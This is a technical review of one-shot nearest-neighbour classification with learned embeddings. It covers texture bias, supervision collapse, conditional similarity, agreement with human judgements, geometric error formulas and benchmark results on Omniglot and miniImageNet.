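A network that prefers shape to colour may still prefer texture to shape. The usual test, which Robert Geirhos and others introduced in 2019, uses images that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically choose the texture in 70% to 80% of these images. This is compatible with the results of Ritter and colleagues, who tested shape against colour, not texture.

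Newer training methods can change the preference for texture, but self-supervised training does not always do so. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025), one self-supervised variant chose shape more often than competing methods but still chose texture in more than half of the cases where the two conflicted. The training images seem to matter a great deal. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images altered to imitate the development of human sight from infancy. These networks came to prefer shape strongly early in training, while an ordinary ResNet-50 stayed at about 43% shape choices. Networks that received the same stages in shuffled order chose shape less often.

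The evidence is less clear for the large pretrained networks now used as frozen embeddings. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that the standard conflict images show no clear shape preference in OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained on captioned images. The paper treats this as a failure of the test, on the grounds that training with captions should favour shape. That reasoning is a little circular, because the expectation about captions could be wrong instead. The paper proposes a refined benchmark, which it also applies to DINOv2.

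However, there are independent reasons to distrust the standard images. In many of them, the conflicting texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the background texture raised an ordinary network's shape score by as much as training on stylised images had raised it on the original test. A score that changes so much with the background is a poor measure of how the network represents shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) uses controlled suppression of individual features to dispute the original conclusion about texture. A published shape score is therefore weak evidence about how an embedding will behave in a particular lookup.

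### Supervision collapse

Training can also remove information from the embedding. A network trained to separate cars from insects has to detect what all cars have in common, but recording how one car differs from another doesn't help with this task. If the new classes are models of car, the lookup depends on those differences. Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, call this loss *supervision collapse*.

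To measure it, they trained a Prototypical Network on 712 ImageNet classes and built a search collection with 130 images from each training class and from each of 130 new classes. The new classes were all devices, a branch of ImageNet missing from the training classes. They then found the nine nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 queries from the new classes.

Only about 5% of the neighbours belonged to the query's class. That is about forty times the rate for random picks from 842 classes, so the embedding had kept some information about the class. But only 34.1% of queries had at least one neighbour of the right class, while 55.3% had two or more from a single training class, which was necessarily wrong, compared with about 4% for random picks. Some of this concentration is harmless, because even a good embedding will retrieve several images from one closely related training class. But Doersch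 and colleagues also show matches between unrelated classes, such as a knot matched with several Gila monsters and a screw matched with buckeyes, which are a kind of nut. The buckeye images looked quite different from each other, with some showing single nuts and one showing a whole pile. The likely explanation is that training had packed all buckeye images tightly together, and some minor pattern in the photograph of the screw was enough to place it among them.

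Doersch and colleagues also report that Prototypical Networks classify about 50% of images from new ImageNet classes correctly, while an ordinary classifier trained on those classes gets about 84% on a similar task, where chance is roughly 5%. This gap overstates the effect of collapse because the ordinary classifier had a large training set for those classes, whereas the Prototypical Network had only the support set.

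The experiment also showed a problem with storing keys permanently. With the standard training procedure, neighbours were close to random even for images from the training classes. Each training episode contained only related classes, such as different kinds of insect, so the network wasn't trained to give a beetle and a Volkswagen Beetle different vectors. One of its layers also let information pass between the images in a batch, which made each embedding depend on the other images in the batch. Doersch and colleagues had to mix unrelated classes in the same episode and replace that layer before they could compare embeddings across episodes. A network can therefore do reasonably well on separate five-way problems and still be unusable for a memory that holds many kinds of object.

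Self-supervised training reduces the collapse because the network must distinguish individual images. When Doersch and colleagues made half of the training episodes self-supervised, the share of queries with two or more neighbours from one wrong training class fell from 55.3% to 43.3%. The share with at least one correct neighbour rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, though just over half of the queries still had none.

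Their second remedy compares images region by region. The system keeps a 14 × 14 grid of vectors for each image instead of a single vector, and each vector in the grid describes one region. For every region of the query, it finds the best-matching regions in a class's stored examples, computes a weighted average of their vectors, and measures the distance to that average. The mean of these distances over all regions is the distance to the class. On a dataset of aircraft types, this raised few-shot accuracy from 51.6% to 79.7%. ImageNet puts all commercial airliners into one class, so training on it does little to make a network preserve the overall differences between them. Comparing an engine with an engine and a tail with a tail apparently recovers some of those differences. The method helps less when parts do not correspond, as in photographs of textures.

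### One embedding and several questions

Even an embedding that has kept species, pose and colour can give only one ranking of the stored examples, but a user who wants to sort the horse photographs first by pose and later by colour needs two. A single stored example does not show which ranking to use, because a photograph labelled "A" could stand for a species, a pose or a colour. Several examples of the class would narrow this down, because a property that varies among them cannot define the class.

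GeneCIS, a benchmark that Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether a system can follow such a choice. As *MagicLens* (2024) describes it, each problem consists of an image, a keyword and a set of candidate images, 13.8 on average. The keyword names an object or attribute, and the system must either focus on it or change it. For example, if the task is to change an object and the keyword is "car", the correct candidate shows a similar scene with a car added.

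Fixed embeddings do badly on these problems. *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) gives results for CLIP, an image-and-text network like SigLIP. Comparing only the images, CLIP ranked a correct candidate first for 17.7% of queries in one group of problems and 9.3% in another, compared with about 7% on average for random choice. Averaging the image's embedding with the keyword's changed the results to 15.6% and 10.8%, so simply adding the condition to the query is not enough.

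The same paper proposes a way to produce a different embedding for each condition without further training. A model that handles both images and text is prompted to describe one aspect of the image, such as the object or the artist's name, in one word. The condition can select only information that the model has. In one example, the model named Childe Hassam as the artist of a painting by George Luks.

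*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) trains an embedding to respond to a text prompt that names the aspect of similarity to compare. Without any training on GeneCIS, it beats the general-purpose network it is built on and roughly equals the best method tuned on that benchmark. Absolute scores in this field remain low. For example, *Preserve-and-Compose Training for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) lists a 2026 method with an overall first-choice score of 16.7%.

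Conditional embeddings also complicate the memory. A key computed for "species" is useless for a query about pose, so the system has to store one key per condition or keep the original images and embed them again. It takes fewer resources to find candidates with a fixed embedding and compare them with a second model. Geirhos and colleagues retrieved the 50 nearest ImageNet photographs for each query and gave them, with their labels, to the general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 83.5% for the lookup alone and 69.6% for Gemini without the neighbours. The gain over the lookup suggests that the right answer was often among the 50 candidates but ranked too low. In principle, the second model's instructions could also specify which aspect to compare.

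The same question is simpler in text, where two sentences can share words but differ in meaning. Suppose a bank sorts customer messages by comparing which words they contain. The query is "how do I cancel my card", and the stored examples are "how do I activate my card" and "please stop the Visa from working". The query shares five of its six words with the first example, so their cosine similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. It shares no words with the second, so their similarity is 0. The lookup would therefore answer "activate". With an embedding that captured the meaning, it should answer "cancel".

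Meaning is not always the better basis for comparison. Medin and colleagues point out that a model of English past tenses can do well by comparing how verbs sound but would probably fail if it compared what they mean. For "sing", the nearest verb by sound might be "ring", whose past tense "rang" correctly suggests "sang", while the nearest by meaning might be "chant", whose past tense "chanted" wrongly suggests "singed".

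### Agreement with human judgements

People usually choose the classes, so it seems reasonable to prefer an embedding that agrees with them about what is similar. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found that networks with high agreement learned best from few examples, but those with low agreement did better than those with moderate agreement.

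Their theory treats learning as a series of answers from a teacher to a student. Each answer states whether a new object is closer to one known object or to another. If the teacher's and the student's embeddings disagree on a share ε of these comparisons, each answer carries only

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C. With 10% disagreement, the student needs 1.9 times as many answers as with none, and with 30% it needs 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. With 90% disagreement the factor is 1.9 again, because a student that knows its comparisons are usually the wrong way round can reverse them. Performance plotted against agreement is therefore U-shaped.

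Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared image similarities in the embeddings of 491 ImageNet networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They also measured the networks' few-shot accuracy on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 1 to 80 labelled examples per class. Accuracy had only a weak linear correlation with how closely a network agreed with people. It was predicted much better by how far that agreement was from the average, whether above or below.

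The theory may not explain the pattern in the data. In the theory, networks at the favourable low end disagree with people on well over half of all comparisons. But a network can have one of the lowest scores among the 491 and still agree with people slightly more than half the time, which would put it near the bottom of the U. The best and worst groups in the main comparison also contain only five networks each, and those may differ in size or training as well as in agreement.

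Low agreement probably harms a nearest-neighbour lookup more than these results suggest. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured accuracy by training small classifiers on the embeddings, and these can learn to reverse a misleading comparison, whereas a lookup cannot. High agreement helps only if the classes also follow human perception. Sucholutsky and Griffiths name protein folding and drug design as fields where human similarity judgements may be the wrong guide.

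### Practical checks

The easiest check is to look at the nearest neighbours of some queries. The collection searched should include images from the training classes as well as the new ones, as in the experiment of Doersch and colleagues. In an ordinary five-way test the candidates are all new classes, so a screw that lies among the buckeyes may still be classified correctly, which hides the collapse. Two useful measures are the share of neighbours with the right label and the largest number from any single wrong class. If the same few images appear for all kinds of queries, the cause is more likely to be hubs than collapse.

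Neighbours beyond the nearest one are also worth checking. Geirhos and colleagues measured how often the neighbour at each rank, down to the hundredth, had the right label. Accuracy declined smoothly with rank and was still above chance at the hundredth neighbour. A steep drop after the first few neighbours could mean that the embedding finds near-copies of the query but does not keep the rest of the class together.

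Listing neighbours shows which images match but not why. Testing with conflicting cues can help explain the matches. The engineer stores one example that matches the query in shape and another that matches it in colour, or whichever two properties matter for the task, and counts how often the lookup returns each label. Ritter and colleagues needed about two days to collect their 30 problems from the web. With so few problems, only a strong preference is convincing, because a system with no preference would choose the shape match in 20 or more of the 30 about 5% of the time. Both stored examples should be different kinds of object from the query, and plain backgrounds prevent matches on the surroundings. The test also has to use the lookup itself. Published shape scores, such as those in *The Shape of Events* (2026), come from a classifier choosing among 16 familiar classes, and its choice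 may differ from the nearest neighbour.

The most direct check is to change one property of an image at a time. *The Shape of Events* shows several ways to do this, such as rotating the hue in steps of 30 degrees, removing colour and texture, and cutting the image into patches and shuffling them. The engineer embeds the original and each altered version and records the cosine similarity between them. These similarities are hard to interpret until they are compared with the similarity between classes. Suppose an apple with its hue changed has a similarity of 0.85 to the original. If the nearest example of another fruit has a similarity of 0.60, colour hardly matters to the lookup, but if it has a similarity of 0.90, changing the colour is enough to produce a wrong answer.

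Whether the embedding should change with colour depends on the task. It should if the system sorts ripe apples from unripe ones, but not if it identifies fruit under different lamps. Artificial changes can also mislead, because a blue apple or a shuffled image may get an odd vector only because it is unlike anything in the training data. Photographs of the same object under different lighting or in different poses take longer to collect but avoid this problem. For text, the engineer can replace words with synonyms and then insert a "not". If the task depends on meaning, the synonyms should leave the embedding nearly unchanged and the "not" should change it noticeably.

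## Estimating when one example is enough

These checks show which properties move an embedding, but they don't give the error rate of a lookup with one stored example per class. An engineer can measure that rate on labelled images. A theory that predicted it from the layout of the embeddings would also explain why one example is enough for some classes and far too little for others. The best-known theorem about nearest neighbours can't predict the rate, because it assumes unlimited stored examples.

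### The guarantee for unlimited examples

Cover and Hart's theorem of 1967 compares the lookup with the best possible rule, which knows how probable each class is for every input. Even that rule makes errors when classes overlap. Let R* be its error rate. For two classes, Cover and Hart proved that the error of the nearest-neighbour rule, as the number of stored examples grows without limit, approaches a value between R* and

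2R*(1 − R*).

If the best possible error is 5%, the lookup's error ends up at no more than 9.5%. Cover and Hart proved this bound under some conditions on the data, and *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) showed that it holds without them.

The proof relies on a large enough memory containing an example almost identical to the query. Suppose 90% of inputs like the query belong to class A and 10% to class B. The best rule always answers A and is wrong 10% of the time. The lookup copies one neighbour's label. That label and the query's true label each have a 90% chance of being A, so they disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

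With one example per class, the nearest stored example is usually far from the query. Suppose the embeddings of class A lie along a straight line and those of class B along a parallel line one unit away. The classes never overlap, so R* is zero, and the lookup's error also approaches zero as more examples are stored. But if the lines are thousands of units long and the memory holds one random point from each, the answer depends almost entirely on which stored point is closer along the lines, so the error is close to 50%.

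*On The Finite-Sample Performance Of The Nearest-Neighbor Classifier* (1994) gives an exact expression for the error with a limited number of examples, but evaluating it requires knowing the full probability distribution of each class. A practical formula would need only a few measurable quantities.

### Four properties of a pair of classes

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, treat each class as a cloud of points, the embeddings of all its images. They found a formula for the chance that a query from class a lies closer to the prototype of class b than to the prototype of its own class, with m stored examples per class. When m = 1, this chance is the error rate of nearest-neighbour lookup with Euclidean distance.

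Let R_a² be the average squared distance between the points of class a and their centre, and R_b² the same for class b. The formula uses these quantities:

- S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a².
- B = R_b²/R_a² − 1 compares the sizes of the clouds. It is zero if they are equally spread out and negative if class a is the wider one.
- D is the effective number of directions in which class a varies. If its variances along its main directions are λ₁, λ₂, ..., then D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...). Equal variances in 25 directions give D = 25. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only 1.5, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.
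- O_a and O_b measure how much each class varies along the line between the two centres. Each is the class's variance along that line, divided by R_a² and multiplied by S.

The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ½ (S + B/m) / √( 1/(mD) + O_b/m + O_a ),

and the error on queries from class a is H(SNR), where H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. H is 50% at 0, 16% at 1 and 2.3% at 2.

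The numerator reflects how much closer the query is, on average, to the right prototype than to the wrong one. The denominator, the square root of the sum of all three terms, is the typical amount by which this difference varies between queries and between choices of stored examples.

### Working through the formula

Two equally spread classes have S = 1 when their centres are as far apart as a typical point is from its own centre. Drawn on paper, the classes would overlap heavily. With one example per class and no variation along the line between the centres, 25 directions give an SNR of 0.5/√(1/25) = 2.5 and an error of 0.6%. With 4 directions, the SNR is 0.5/√(1/4) = 1 and the error is 16%.

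| Directions D | Overlaps O_a and O_b | Error, 1 example | Error, 5 examples | Error, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 25 | 0 | 0.6% | below 0.001% | 0% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 15% | 8.1% | 5.7% |

We can see why more directions help by measuring distances in units where R_a² = R_b² = 1. The average squared distance between a query and a stored example of its own class is 2, because each contributes 1 by deviating from the class centre. For a stored example of the other class, the average is 3, because the squared distance between the centres adds another 1. The example of the right class is therefore closer by an average of 1 in squared distance.

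That lead is unreliable if the query and the stored example often deviate from their centre in similar or opposite ways. Two photographs of a dog might both show it from the left, or one might show it from the left and the other from the right. With only 4 directions of variation, these matches and mismatches change the squared distance by a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the lead. With 25 directions, matches in some tend to cancel mismatches in others, and the standard deviation falls to 0.4.

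The benefit comes from dividing the same amount of variation among more directions, whereas adding variation increases the error. If class a and class b each vary in 25 further directions, as strongly as in the first 25, D doubles to 50 but S falls to 0.5, and the error rises from 0.6% to 3.9%. The theory is also consistent with the finding that hubs become more common in high dimensions, because the random points in the simulations behind that finding did not belong to separate classes, so there was no distance between centres to outweigh the noise.

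Averaging several examples reduces the same noise. Because the formula contains the product mD, six examples of a class with 4 directions work about as well as one example of a class with 24 directions.

Variation along the line between the centres causes more errors than variation at right angles to it. Suppose two species of bird differ mainly in colour. Changes of pose move a photograph's embedding at right angles to the line between the species, which does little harm, but changes of lighting move it along the line towards the other species. If 2% of each class's variance lies along the line, the error with one example rises from 0.6% to 3.9%, and five examples reduce it to 0.3%. If 10% lies along the line, the error is still 8.1% with five examples, because O_a comes from the query and averaging more stored examples doesn't remove it. So when accuracy hardly improves between one example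 and five, the embedding is probably the cause, and a better embedding would help more than further examples.

These figures come from the short formula, which omits smaller terms that Kishida lists in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*. Two of these terms reflect how much stored examples differ in their distance from the centre. They shrink with the square of m, so they matter most when m is 1. A third is large when both classes vary in the same directions. For two normally distributed classes that share all 25 directions, the three terms add 0.08 to the 0.04 under the square root, and the error is about 7% instead of 0.6%. With 4 shared directions, it is about 28% instead of 16%. More directions still reduce the error, but the short formula can greatly underestimate the error from a single example.

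### When one class is more spread out

Unequal spread can make one-shot errors much more common for one class than for the other. If R_a² and the squared distance between the centres stay at 1 but class b is more compact, with R_b² = 0.5, a query from class a has an average squared distance of 2 to its own stored example and 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 to class b's, so its lead falls to 0.5. For a query from class b the averages are 1 and 2.5, a lead of 1.5. With 25 directions and no overlap, the formula gives an error of 11% for class a and practically zero for class b.

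Queries from the wider class tend to match the stored example of the compact class, which acts much like a hub. Sorscher and colleagues found that, with one example of each flower, an image network's embeddings correctly classified 87% of prairie gentian photographs but only 44% of plumbago photographs, which is worse than chance. They saw the same kind of asymmetry with other simple decision rules. The asymmetry shrinks as the number of examples grows, because the formula divides B by m.

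### Tests on image networks and macaque neurons

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They took 1,000 new classes from ImageNet-21k, the full collection of more than 21,000 classes, with 500 photographs of each. For every possible pair of new classes, such as coati and numbat, they classified queries as one or the other, so chance accuracy was 50%.

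Average accuracy was 92.0% with one example per class and 98.6% with five, which was only slightly below the result for the classes used in training. With five examples, accuracy was only 56% when the network had random weights and 66% when the system compared raw pixels, so here too most of the accuracy came from training on other classes.

The formula also predicted which pairs would be difficult. Sorscher and colleagues measured the properties of every pair and found excellent agreement between predicted and actual five-shot errors. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) reports a good match with one and two examples as well, so the omitted terms were presumably small for most of these pairs. However, this was a favourable test, because the photographs of the new classes came from the same collection as those of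 the training classes.

In the same experiments, class names gave slightly higher accuracy than single photographs. The researchers converted names into vectors with a language model and fitted a rotation, shift and scaling that mapped the names of the 1,000 training classes onto their average images. Prototypes placed with this map for the new classes gave 93.4% accuracy. They were further from the true centres than single photographs were, but the line between two of them ran in a direction along which the classes varied less, and this outweighed the poorer position. Two photographs per class gave higher accuracy than the names.

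The researchers also applied the formula to recordings from macaque monkeys looking at 64 computer-generated objects. They treated the activity of 168 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, as the embedding. Five-shot accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for an earlier area called V4. On the same images, ResNet50 reached 93% and AlexNet, an older network, 80%. The formula predicted the errors well here too. This supports the geometry as an account of how well classes can be learned from the recorded activity, but a computer learned them from five examples using the recordings, not the monkeys themselves.

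The measured number of directions, D, was about 35 in ResNet50 and 12 in the inferotemporal cortex, far fewer than the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet50 embedding. With several examples per class, D also affects whether it is better to store prototypes or every example. In ResNet50, nearest-neighbour lookup needed roughly exp(D/10) examples per class to overtake prototypes, which is about 33 when D is 35. The memories used in few-shot work hold far fewer examples per class.

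### Newer tests

In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (2025), St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris repeated the test with brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They sorted the photographs into 12 broad categories, such as food and sport. A version of the formula that includes the directions shared by both classes predicted five-shot error very accurately.

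They also found that the properties in the formula do not vary independently. Across brain areas and network layers, classes tended to vary in fewer directions on average where the average distance between centres was greater (a correlation of −0.86). The worked examples above change one property at a time, but changing the embedding usually changes several, and their effects may cancel. In the human scans, only a greater distance between centres tended to go with higher accuracy. In the early layers of image networks, the number of directions mattered more.

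Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, extended this approach to problems with hundreds of classes and tested 36 vision, audio and language models. To isolate the effect of overlap, their main experiment randomly rotated each class's cloud around its own centre. This preserves the cloud's size, its number of directions and the distances between centres, but destroys any alignment between the cloud's variation and the other centres. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100% for the largest DINOv3 network on 1,000 ImageNet classes, and from 55% to 100% for the language model Llama-3.1-8B on predicting words in children's stories.

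In these models, almost every error came from images or words that deviated towards another class, and hardly any came from the size of the clouds. Among 89 ImageNet classes of nearly equal size, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. However, Avidan and colleagues calculated each centre from many examples (about 1,300 per class for ImageNet). This removes the noise from stored examples, which is a large part of the error in a one-shot lookup. The result therefore shows how much O_a matters, but the other terms may not be negligible when m is 1.

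A theory that assumes normally distributed variation initially overestimated accuracy for all 36 models, because extreme deviations were more common than in a normal distribution. Avidan and colleagues corrected it by enlarging all the clouds in the calculation by a factor fitted to each model, about 1.3 for the largest DINOv3 network. The function H also assumes normally distributed variation. Very small predicted errors, such as the 0.02% in the table, are the least trustworthy because they depend on rare deviations.

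### Guarantees without a normal distribution

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, derive upper bounds on the error without assuming that classes are normally distributed. The main quantity is a class's variance along the line between two class centres, divided by the squared distance between the centres. They find that self-supervised training greatly reduces this quantity even when the classes remain widely spread in other directions. This helps explain how a network trained without labels can support one-shot lookup without packing each class tightly.

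Such limits are much more cautious than the formula. In the example with O_a = 0.02, the limit for known centres is about 8%, compared with 0.02% for a normal distribution. Luthra and colleagues prove that no limit based only on variances can improve on the factor of 4 that produces this figure. Having few examples adds further uncertainty. An earlier version of the limit, which they quote, gives an upper limit of about 35 for the same two classes with one example each, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Their new limits are close to measured errors at the numbers of examples they consider practical.

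In *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning*, Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee that holds for a single example, under strong conditions. They consider adding one new class to an existing classifier. An input gets the new label if its dot product with the stored example, rescaled to length 1, is at least a threshold θ. The guarantee requires that the new class fit inside a ball, that the stored example be further from the origin than the ball's radius, and that neither the old inputs nor the new class be too concentrated in a small region.

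For example, suppose the old inputs fill a ball of radius 1 evenly and the new class fills a ball of radius 0.4 evenly. Let the stored example have length 0.8 and set θ to 0.3. Their theorem then gives these upper limits:

| Dimensions | Old inputs wrongly given the new label | New inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 36% |
| 35 | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 2% |

Both limits shrink exponentially with the number of dimensions, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat surface through its centre, so a flat boundary a short distance from the centre cuts off very little of the ball.

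Real embeddings do not fill balls evenly. A ResNet50 class varies mainly in about 35 directions of a 2,048-dimensional space, so using 2,048 in the theorem would greatly overstate the guarantee. The theorem does show that one example can be enough in principle, and that a compact class in many dimensions is the favourable case.

### Which example the memory holds

Sorscher and colleagues' formula averages over all the examples the memory might hold, but a system in use has only one of them. The effect of this difference is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose class A is normally distributed around 0 and class B around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary lies halfway between the two stored examples.

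| Stored example of A | Stored example of B | Boundary | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.3% | 11% | 5.4% |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.02% | 31% | 15% |

The average error over all random choices of stored examples is 5.3%. About 3% of choices move the boundary by 1.5 or more, as in the last row, so a particular memory can misclassify nearly a third of one class despite this average.

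The choice of example matters less when a class varies equally in many directions, because nearly all of its points are then about the same distance from the centre. It matters more in classes with outliers, such as a photograph of a dog mostly hidden behind a sofa. An engineer could label twenty photographs and store the most typical one, but the system would then depend on twenty labelled examples instead of one.

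The short formula also compares only two classes at a time. More candidates create more ways to be wrong, but Sorscher and colleagues derive an extension for this case that depends on the same properties.

### Statistics that one example cannot supply

The most serious practical limit is that a single example provides none of the formula's inputs. Sorscher and colleagues measured them from 500 photographs per class. With one stored example each, an engineer can measure only the distance between the two examples, which mixes the distance between the centres with the spread of both classes. A squared distance of 3 could come from any of these pairs:

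| Squared distance between centres | R_a² and R_b² | Error with 25 directions and no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 0 | almost 0% |
| 1 | 1 each | 0.6% |
| 0 | 1.5 each | 50% |

A second example of each class would give a rough estimate of the spread, because the squared distance between two examples of the same class is 2R_a² on average. It would give almost no information about D or the overlaps. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) concludes that estimating the variation within classes is the main bottleneck for linear classifiers with few examples, and suggests that engineers stop labelling once the estimate has used up the available directions.

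The alternative is to borrow the missing statistics from classes with many examples. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar by assuming that a new concept varies about as much as familiar ones. In ResNet50 this would have worked reasonably well on average, because the new classes had nearly the same geometry as the training classes, with centres slightly closer together and slightly more overlap. But individual classes can differ in width as much as prairie gentian and plumbago do, and a single photograph of each flower would not have shown which class was wider.

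## Measuring accuracy on new classes

Researchers can measure these errors with labelled test photographs, though they cannot predict them from one photograph of each flower. Most published scores for one-shot systems come from tests on new classes in a familiar domain. For example, a network trained on characters may be tested on characters from other scripts. The scores have risen a great deal since 2015, but they depend heavily on how the researchers built the test.

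### Early scores on characters, photographs and text

The early systems differ more in accuracy on 20-way Omniglot problems than on 5-way ones. Vinyals and colleagues published the first four rows of this table, and Kaiser and colleagues added the last one with the same set-up.

| System | 5-way one-shot | 20-way one-shot | 20-way five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.7% | 26.7% | 42.6% |
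| Ordinary classifier, last layer removed | 80.0% | 69.5% | 89.1% |
| Siamese network | 96.7% | 88.0% | 96.5% |
| Matching Networks | 98.1% | 93.8% | 98.5% |
| Memory module | 98.4% | 95.0% | 98.6% |

With 20 candidates and one example of each, the error rate is 12.0% for the Siamese network, 6.2% for Matching Networks and 5.0% for the memory module. With five examples of each, all three are wrong on fewer than 4% of queries. Kaiser and colleagues call their results similar to those of Matching Networks, which seems right, since the two differ by only about one percentage point with one example.

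Accuracy was much lower on photographs. In 5-way one-shot problems on miniImageNet, an ordinary classifier's embeddings gave 36.6%, and Matching Networks scored between 41.2% and 46.6%. The version that scored 46.6% used full context embeddings and also adjusted its weights on the five support images, so it was no longer a pure lookup.

Vinyals and colleagues also removed 118 randomly chosen classes from the full ImageNet collection, trained on the rest, and built 5-way problems from the 118. Embeddings from the Inception classifier scored 87.6%. Matching Networks started from Inception's weights, trained further on one-shot episodes, and scored 93.2%, which nearly halves the error. Raw pixels scored 42.0% here but only 23.0% on miniImageNet, although both tests use ImageNet photographs and five candidates. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so comparing scores between the two tests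 is risky.

The same system did poorly on text. In each problem, the memory held five sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, each with one word missing. The system had to match a new sentence with a blank to the stored sentence missing the same word. For example, one stored sentence is about paying creditors so many cents on the dollar, with "dollar" left out. A query missing the same word might be about exchange rates and have little else in common with it. None of the words removed from the test sentences had been removed in training. Matching Networks got 32.4% right with one example per word and 38.2% with three, compared with 20% by chance.

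Vinyals and colleagues give an upper bound of 72.8%, from a language model trained on all the words. That model also had an easier task, because it filled the blank with each of the five candidate words and picked the most probable sentence, whereas Matching Networks never received the words. The 40-point gap therefore reflects the difference between the tasks as well as the quality of the embedding.

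### Scores with frozen embeddings

Frozen embeddings have since made 5-way miniImageNet fairly easy. Mouchon stored DINOv2 embeddings of one photograph per class and got 91.6% accuracy, with no training on miniImageNet episodes. The same lookup with I-JEPA, a network that learned by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of images, got 74.1%, so the 17.5-point difference comes from the embedding. These figures are from single runs on modest numbers of images, and Mouchon gives no confidence intervals.

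Small networks trained only on miniImageNet have improved far less. Malo and colleagues got 48.3% from Prototypical Networks in 2026 and 52.8% with their new encoder. Their Prototypical Networks score is 1.1 points lower than the original 2017 score. They attribute the gap to not having the original random seeds and settings. A one-point difference between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

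A harder test, now standard for image-and-text networks, uses eleven datasets and makes every class in a dataset a candidate, which means 1,000 classes for ImageNet. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* gives average scores for linear classifiers, rather than lookups, fitted to one photograph per class without class names. DINOv3 reached 62.0%, DINOv2 57.6% and the original DINO 42.9%. With one example per class, linear classifiers and lookups tend to give similar results on well-scaled embeddings. With 16 photographs per class, DINOv3's linear classifier reached 86.2%.

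The same paper's main method also uses the class names. With PE-Core-L, a large image-and-text network, its one-shot accuracy averages 87.1%, but PE-Core-L scored 83.8% from the class names alone. The single photograph added only 3.3 points, so most of the accuracy does not come from the example. Accuracy also varies widely between datasets, from 70.3% on types of aircraft to 98.1% on Caltech101, a collection of varied objects.

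### Errors within and between alphabets

Lake and colleagues tested how much of the progress on Omniglot came from easier versions of the task. They retrained Prototypical Networks for 20-way one-shot problems in which all candidates come from one alphabet, as in their original test. The table gives error rates and includes Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), their own system, which models characters as sequences of pen strokes.

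| Training characters | Candidates | Prototypical Networks | Ordinary classifier | BPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 from 40 alphabets, counting rotations | Any alphabet | 4.0% | | |
| 3,856 from 30 alphabets, counting rotations | One alphabet | 6.0% | | |
| 964 from 30 alphabets | One alphabet | 13.7% | 13.5% | 3.3% |
| 146 from 5 alphabets | One alphabet | 30.1% | 23.2% | 4.3% and 4.0% |

(The last row covers two different choices of five alphabets. The figures for the two networks are averages.)

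People made errors on 4.5% of the original problems, which Lake and colleagues treat as an upper limit because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

The rise from 4.0% to 13.7% may not come from similar candidates alone, because the training data changed as well. The first two rows are a closer comparison, since both count rotated characters as extra classes. Between those rows, restricting the candidates to one alphabet goes with a rise of only two points, part of which may come from having fewer training characters. Removing the rotated classes then adds another 7.7 points, but this comparison is also imperfect because Lake and colleagues trained on 60-way episodes with the rotated classes and on 20-way episodes without them.

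The candidates had a larger effect on the variational homoencoder, which learns to generate characters as well as classify them. Its error was 4.8% on the easier version and 18.7% on the original, which again provided fewer training classes.

With five training alphabets, Prototypical Networks made more errors than an ordinary classifier's embeddings, and with thirty alphabets the two were about equal. Laenen and Bertinetto similarly found, using photographs, that training on episodes has no advantage over simpler methods. When BPL was trained on five alphabets instead of thirty, its error rose by only 1.0 point for one choice of five and 0.7 for the other, though its training data also included recordings of how people drew the characters.

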